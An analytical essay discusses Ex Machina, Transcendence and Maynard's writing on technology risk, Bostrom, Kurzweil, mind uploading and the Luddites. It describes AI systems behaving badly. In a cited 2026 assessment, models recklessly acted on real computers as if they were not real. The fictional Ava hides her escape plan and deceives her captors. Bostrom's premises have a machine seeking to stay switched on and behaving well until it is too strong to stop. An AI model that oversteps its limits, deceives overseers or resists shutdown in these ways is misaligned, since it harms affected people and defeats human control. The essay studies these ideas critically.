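The comparison mostly fails on the machine's side. Ava knows the limits of her confinement, wants to escape and hides her plan from Nathan. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The models treated other people's real computers as if they weren't real, which is the opposite of the mistake Plato's prisoners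 make when they take shadows for real things. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate incident reported by UK government testers.

The incidents support a worry about containment, but not the idea of a machine that escapes by charming people. Someone who had learned about AI risk from Ava would have been watching for deceit, when the failure in these cases was carelessness.

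### Ava as a prisoner

Viewers can also see Ava as the victim. Nathan keeps her locked up, plans to wipe her memory, and stores the bodies of her predecessors in his bedroom cupboards. Most people would forgive a human prisoner who lied to escape.

Ava walks away as Caleb begs her to open the door, and *Ghosting In The Shell* (2021), an essay on the film, says it is hard not to conclude that she is "coldly self-interested if not evil". It also attributes that view to Alex Garland, who wrote and directed the film. But it cautions against Nathan's standard, by which Ava proves her humanity by using someone else for her own ends, because Nathan is paranoid and uses everyone around him. Reading Ava as a captive explains her lies well, but it doesn't explain why she had to leave Caleb behind a locked door, unless she feared that anyone who knew what she was might bring her back.

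Feminist critics have focused on what Nathan chose to build. File 770's *Ex Machina Probes the Mind Within the Machine* points to his collection of robot sex slaves and to Ava's conventional white beauty, and concludes that the film is less about bad robots than about "how terrible we are". Angela Watercutter's 2015 Wired article, *Ex Machina Has a Serious Fembot Problem*, is harder on the film itself, objecting that its cleverest character still gets what she wants by flirting. *Robotic Pollocks in the Age of Amazon* sets aside sympathy for Ava and treats Nathan as the product of an economy in which intention no longer matters.

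These readings don't contradict Maynard's account of how manipulation works, because a prisoner with a just cause can exploit a weakness as well as a villain can. But they weaken the moral a viewer might take from it, that Caleb should have treated his sympathy as a flaw in his defences and ignored it. Part of what Ava tells Caleb is true, and he is right when he comes to see Nathan, in Scientific American's words, as "an abusive, binge-drinking megalomaniac". If he had ignored his sympathy, he would have gone home safely and left Ava to be erased.

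They also put more of the blame on Nathan. He chose the visitor, designed Ava's face and made her need an accomplice, so he planned the manipulation before she did. This strengthens Maynard's case against inventors who answer to nobody. It also makes the case more demanding, because if Ava has a mind, Nathan should also have considered her interests and those of the models in the cupboards.

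## Transcendence: superintelligence, the singularity and mind uploading

The dangerous machine in *Transcendence* is a copy of a man's mind. A militant from the group RIFT (Revolutionary Independence from Technology) shoots Will Caster, an AI researcher, after a talk. He survives the wound, but the bullet carried polonium and he has only weeks to live, as Rusty Niall recounts in a newsletter about the film. His wife Evelyn has his brain scanned and its contents copied into a computer. After he dies, she connects the copy to the internet, where it makes a fortune and grows rapidly more capable. It then develops nanotechnology that can heal injured people and also control them. Evelyn eventually turns against it and works with RIFT, the US government and some former colleagues to persuade it to accept a virus, which destroys the copy and takes down the internet.

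On his blog, 2020 Science, Maynard writes that *Transcendence* "is not a great movie" but offers "surprising and sometimes startling insights" into how technologies are developing and the moral problems they may raise. The plot suits his book because it combines computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology in one machine and includes people who hate the result enough to kill. The BFI's review, *Transcendence*, describes the story as "classic Frankenstein", although here Evelyn is the creator and her husband becomes the monster.

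### Base code and mistakes nobody can undo

Maynard's worry in chapter nine extends beyond a single runaway machine like the copy of Will. ASU College of Global Futures' *How our mastery of biological, physical and cyber "base code" is transforming* (2021) reproduces a long passage from the chapter, with a new commentary by Maynard. "Base code" is his term for the basic units from which people can build things: the ones and zeroes of computing, the four bases of DNA, and atoms and molecules.

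Programmers control digital code because people invented it, but nobody designed DNA, and Maynard calls coding with it "fiendishly complicated". Still, scientists can now read an organism's DNA into a computer, edit the sequence there and order the new version by post. Engineers have also made standard biological parts that others can assemble without knowing how each one works. In 2016, teams that included many students altered bacteria for an annual competition, to detect toxins in Chinese medicine and to kill a mite that attacks bees.

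Maynard concludes that people may be more likely than ever to make serious and irreversible mistakes. He compares humanity to a twelve-year-old who crashes a laptop by tinkering with its operating system, except that nobody can restore the planet by reinstalling it. The comparison probably exaggerates how fragile living systems are, since a badly designed microbe will often just die. However, it is right that some mistakes can't be undone, because a company can recall a faulty phone but not an organism that has spread and reproduced.

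In this argument, AI is one more technology that strengthens the others. People cause the disaster, and they don't need superintelligence to do it. Maynard worries that anyone who focuses only on familiar crises, such as climate change, will miss the danger.

His evidence that the present moment is special is weaker. He admits every generation thinks it lives at a turning point. He then cites Klaus Schwab's idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution and supports it by calling Schwab's World Economic Forum a highly respected organisation, which is no reason to believe the idea.

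### Bostrom's argument

Maynard discusses superintelligence in chapter eight. The excerpt on his blog starts with a January 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California, where experts drew up guidelines for beneficial AI research. Scientists had met there in 1975 to set safety guidelines for recombinant DNA. The parallel presents powerful AI as a hazard that researchers can prepare for. It also shows a limit of such preparation, since both meetings consisted mainly of experts, and responsible innovation is supposed to include everyone else.

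One of the 2017 principles warned against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out what might follow if those limits are high, in *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument has five main premises:

1. People dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence, so a system far more intelligent than people could gain power over them.
2. Intelligence and goals can vary independently. A system could be extremely capable and still pursue almost any final goal, including a pointless one.
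3. Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged, become more capable and acquire resources.
4. Once machines can improve machines, the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence could be fast, perhaps so fast that the first such system has no rival.
5. Specifying human values precisely enough for a machine is very hard, and a system with other aims might behave well until it was too strong to stop.

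Together, these premises suggest that the first superintelligence could be catastrophic without hating anyone. Caster's copy fits the third premise well. It heals people and cleans up the environment, so its aims look benevolent, but it gathers money, computers and followers along the way.

The premises show that a catastrophe is possible, not that it is likely. Even if a system could have almost any goal, we would still need to know which goals training will produce, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is about that. There is also a difficulty with the first premise. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of the book, objects that we don't know what we mean by "intelligence", which makes any forecast very uncertain. Bostrom can partly avoid this problem by talking about particular abilities instead, such as research, persuasion or breaking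 into computers. A machine much better than people at all three would be dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

Bostrom's concerns are compatible with Maynard's. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage (2015), then also at Arizona State University, reviewed Bostrom's book respectfully and connected it to responsible innovation. But Bostrom is concerned with a machine that pursues its own goal too well, while Maynard's base-code argument is about people who don't understand what they are changing. Maynard also claims in chapter eight that a machine can manipulate people without being superintelligent, so anyone who waits for superintelligence before worrying about manipulation will start too late.

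### Kurzweil and the extension of curves

Bostrom declines to say when superintelligence will arrive. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* contrasts him with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gives dates. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, Kurzweil has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can. By 2045, he says, people will have merged with machines and multiplied their effective intelligence a billion times. He calls this the singularity. As Westfahl (2014) points out in *The Colossus of Northern California*, the film's makers borrowed the idea and renamed it "transcendence".

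Kurzweil's case rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that each generation of technology helps people build the next, so progress grows exponentially and biology can't keep up. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he writes that the basic operations of the brain are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. He expects the singularity to free people from the limits of their bodies and brains.

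In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because it goes to infinity. Exponential growth has no such point, because something that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date. To reach infinity by a fixed date, a quantity has to double faster and faster.

In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess takes Kurzweil at his word and has the rate of progress double in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on. If the intervals keep halving, 14 + 7 + 3.5 + ... never exceeds 28, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years. Bess calls this absurd if taken literally, and he must be right, because nobody can build infinitely many things. But we can't tell from the sum whether progress will slow down before or after machines overtake people.

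Early data don't settle this either, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, reaching 2^*t* after *t* years. Another also starts at 1 but follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, given by 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^−*t*).

| Years | Doubling yearly | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
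| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two curves differ by about 3 per cent, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. Someone who extended the doubling curve from there would be wrong by a factor of two at year ten and of more than thirty at year fifteen. The height of the ceiling matters just as much. With a ceiling of a million, the S-curve would reach 1,023 after ten years, almost the same as the doubling curve. So although growth can't go on for ever, that isn't very reassuring unless you also have a reason to think the limit is close.

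The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that people like Kurzweil had skipped this step. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he argued that they extended Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, indefinitely and applied it to biology and the mind. The law held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a target and spent huge sums to meet it, and nobody had promised anything similar for brains.

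He also doubted that progress was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power, and he thought his own lifetime had brought much less. This is the weakest part of his article, because the comparison depends on which inventions you pick. One reader replied that they had shared this impression at first but changed their mind while writing out a list.

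Nordmann's best example is the brain-computer interface. In 2002 people could use one to send a computer 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 such communication would be as fast as speech. Nordmann objected that using the interfaces took exhausting concentration, and that going further would require much more knowledge of how thoughts relate to events in the brain. By 2026, patients with surgical implants were communicating at speeds approaching natural conversation, so the enthusiasts were late but closer than he expected. The implants don't support the further idea, which Nordmann mocks, that a computer could transmit our thoughts before we think them.

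Nordmann's criticism applies to Maynard too. Nordmann criticises a 2002 US National Science Foundation report on converging technologies. Maynard relies on the 2003 book version in chapter nine and says that its editors, Mike Roco and Bill Bainbridge, "had a point". Nordmann thinks that collaboration across fields makes experts less careful, since the physicist has to trust the biologist and both have an interest in the project sounding exciting. That is a fair warning about any argument from convergence. Maynard's argument is less vulnerable than Kurzweil's because people can do irreversible damage with the tools they already have, so it doesn't depend on a predicted date or on growth that never slows.

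Nordmann also complained that dreams of the singularity divert public debate from the real problems of technological changes already under way. That complaint doesn't fit Maynard well, since mail-order DNA is one of those changes.

Kurzweil and Bostrom both rely on a feedback loop in which machines help build better machines. Runaway progress requires each improvement to shorten the wait for the next, and a shortage of chips or tractable problems could interrupt that.

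Maynard wrote in 2018 that we were still a long way from mastering DNA, which suggests another limit on how fast technology could advance. A machine can write code faster, but a biologist who wants to know whether an edited organism is safe still has to grow it and wait. Caster's copy heals people almost at once, but that isn't evidence of how long real medicine would take.

### Copying a mind

Whether anyone could upload Caster's mind is easily confused with whether the result would be Will, and both are open to doubt. Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014) invited the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the neuroscientist Christof Koch to explain what uploading a mind would take and what worried them about strong AI. Uploading and strong AI are separate subjects, since engineers could build a superintelligence without copying anyone.

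Maynard's discussion of DNA helps with the practical question, although he is writing about genes. Scientists can copy a genome into a computer because they know to record the order of four bases. But Maynard notes that layers of epigenetic code also affect how genes are expressed, so the sequence alone is incomplete. Nobody has a complete list of what to record for a brain. It would include which cells connect, probably how strongly, and perhaps a good deal of chemistry.

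Scale is another obstacle. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map is also not a working mind. Uploading may still be possible, because if a mind depends only on how the parts of a brain interact, a detailed enough simulation ought to think. But it is fantasy that Evelyn could do it in a few weeks while in hiding.

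Even if the upload worked, nothing physical would pass from Will to the computer, whereas Kusanagi keeps her brain when she changes bodies. The film makes this easy to overlook because Will dies before the copy wakes, so there is never more than one Will on screen. If Evelyn had switched the copy on a week earlier, there would have been two, one of them dying in bed. They couldn't both be the same individual, and the dying man might take little comfort from knowing that the copy would survive.

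One possible answer is the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that strict identity isn't what matters in survival. On this view, if someone with Will's memories and character carries on, Will has most of what he had reason to want. People's intuitions differ sharply, and no brain scan could settle the disagreement, because both sides can agree on every physical fact.

Whether the copy is really Will matters less than it seems to for everyone except the Casters. A faithful copy would begin with recognisably human values, which is an advantage over a machine with arbitrary goals. But it would also be a person with enormous power and no equals, and it could alter itself. The residents of the town where the copy sets up its laboratory have good reason to fear it even if it really is Will.

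### Luddites old and new

Maynard says his podcast reading from chapter nine is about "Luddism, and the movie Transcendence". The excerpt on his blog begins with the hanging of fourteen men at York Castle on 15 January 1813 for what he calls "crimes associated with technological activism". Executed Today's *1813* dates the hangings to 16 January and describes the crimes in harsher terms. A court had convicted most of the men of attacking a mill, and three other Luddites had recently been hanged for assassinating a wool manufacturer.

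The state was violent too. The government sent about 12,000 troops against the movement and made machine-breaking a capital offence, according to National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*. It also worked to make the Luddites look foolish, which helped turn their name into an insult. The Luddites were right to fear for their livelihoods. Britain had 250,000 handloom weavers around 1800 and only 7,000 about sixty years later.

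Maynard defends the Luddites against the use of their name as an insult. In *What's a Luddite?* (2023), he writes that the word has a much richer history than a naive rejection of technology. A summary on his website, *A Philosophy of Being Human*, explains that the Luddites' quarrel was with wealthy industrialists who were robbing them of their way of life. Historical scholarship supports him. In *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, Griffin finds that the machine-breakers of 1811 to 1830 tended to object to what machinery did to labour and society, not to innovation itself.

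He is also sympathetic to their successors. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes towards a neo-Luddite manifesto in 1990, and Maynard calls parts of it "rather contentious" in *Rise of the Luddites*. But he thinks Glendinning, thoughtful technologists and teenagers who give up their phones share the idea that technology can harm people if it isn't developed responsibly, and he suggests that this may not be such a bad approach.

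That is a generous reading, and it leaves out much of what Glendinning wanted. Sale reports in *Neo-Luddites and Lessons from the Luddites* that she thought regulating or eliminating individual technologies was not enough and called for a new worldview. She opposed technologies that come from seeing rationality as the key to human potential. Even if a company consulted everyone affected by its AI system, as responsible innovation calls for, she would still have objected to the system. Maynard's common thread is also broad enough to include most people who work on AI safety.

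In chapter nine, Maynard at least gives violence its own heading, "Techno-Terrorism", after a section called "Enter the Neo-Luddites". The original Luddites are harder to divide this way, since the same movement defended livelihoods, smashed machines and killed a man. It makes more sense to judge the grievance and the method separately, because the weavers had a just complaint but it did not excuse the murder.

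The distinction matters in practice now. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre, has published a warning from Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, that opposition to technology could become a major driver of political violence. This is a forecast, and officials who took it too literally could treat peaceful critics as suspects, much as the British government used spies and ridicule against the Luddites. RIFT makes the opposite mistake by treating a valid concern as grounds for violence. Its members are right that Caster's research could lead to a machine nobody can control, but he is only a scientist giving talks until they shoot him, which gives Evelyn a reason to upload his mind to a computer.
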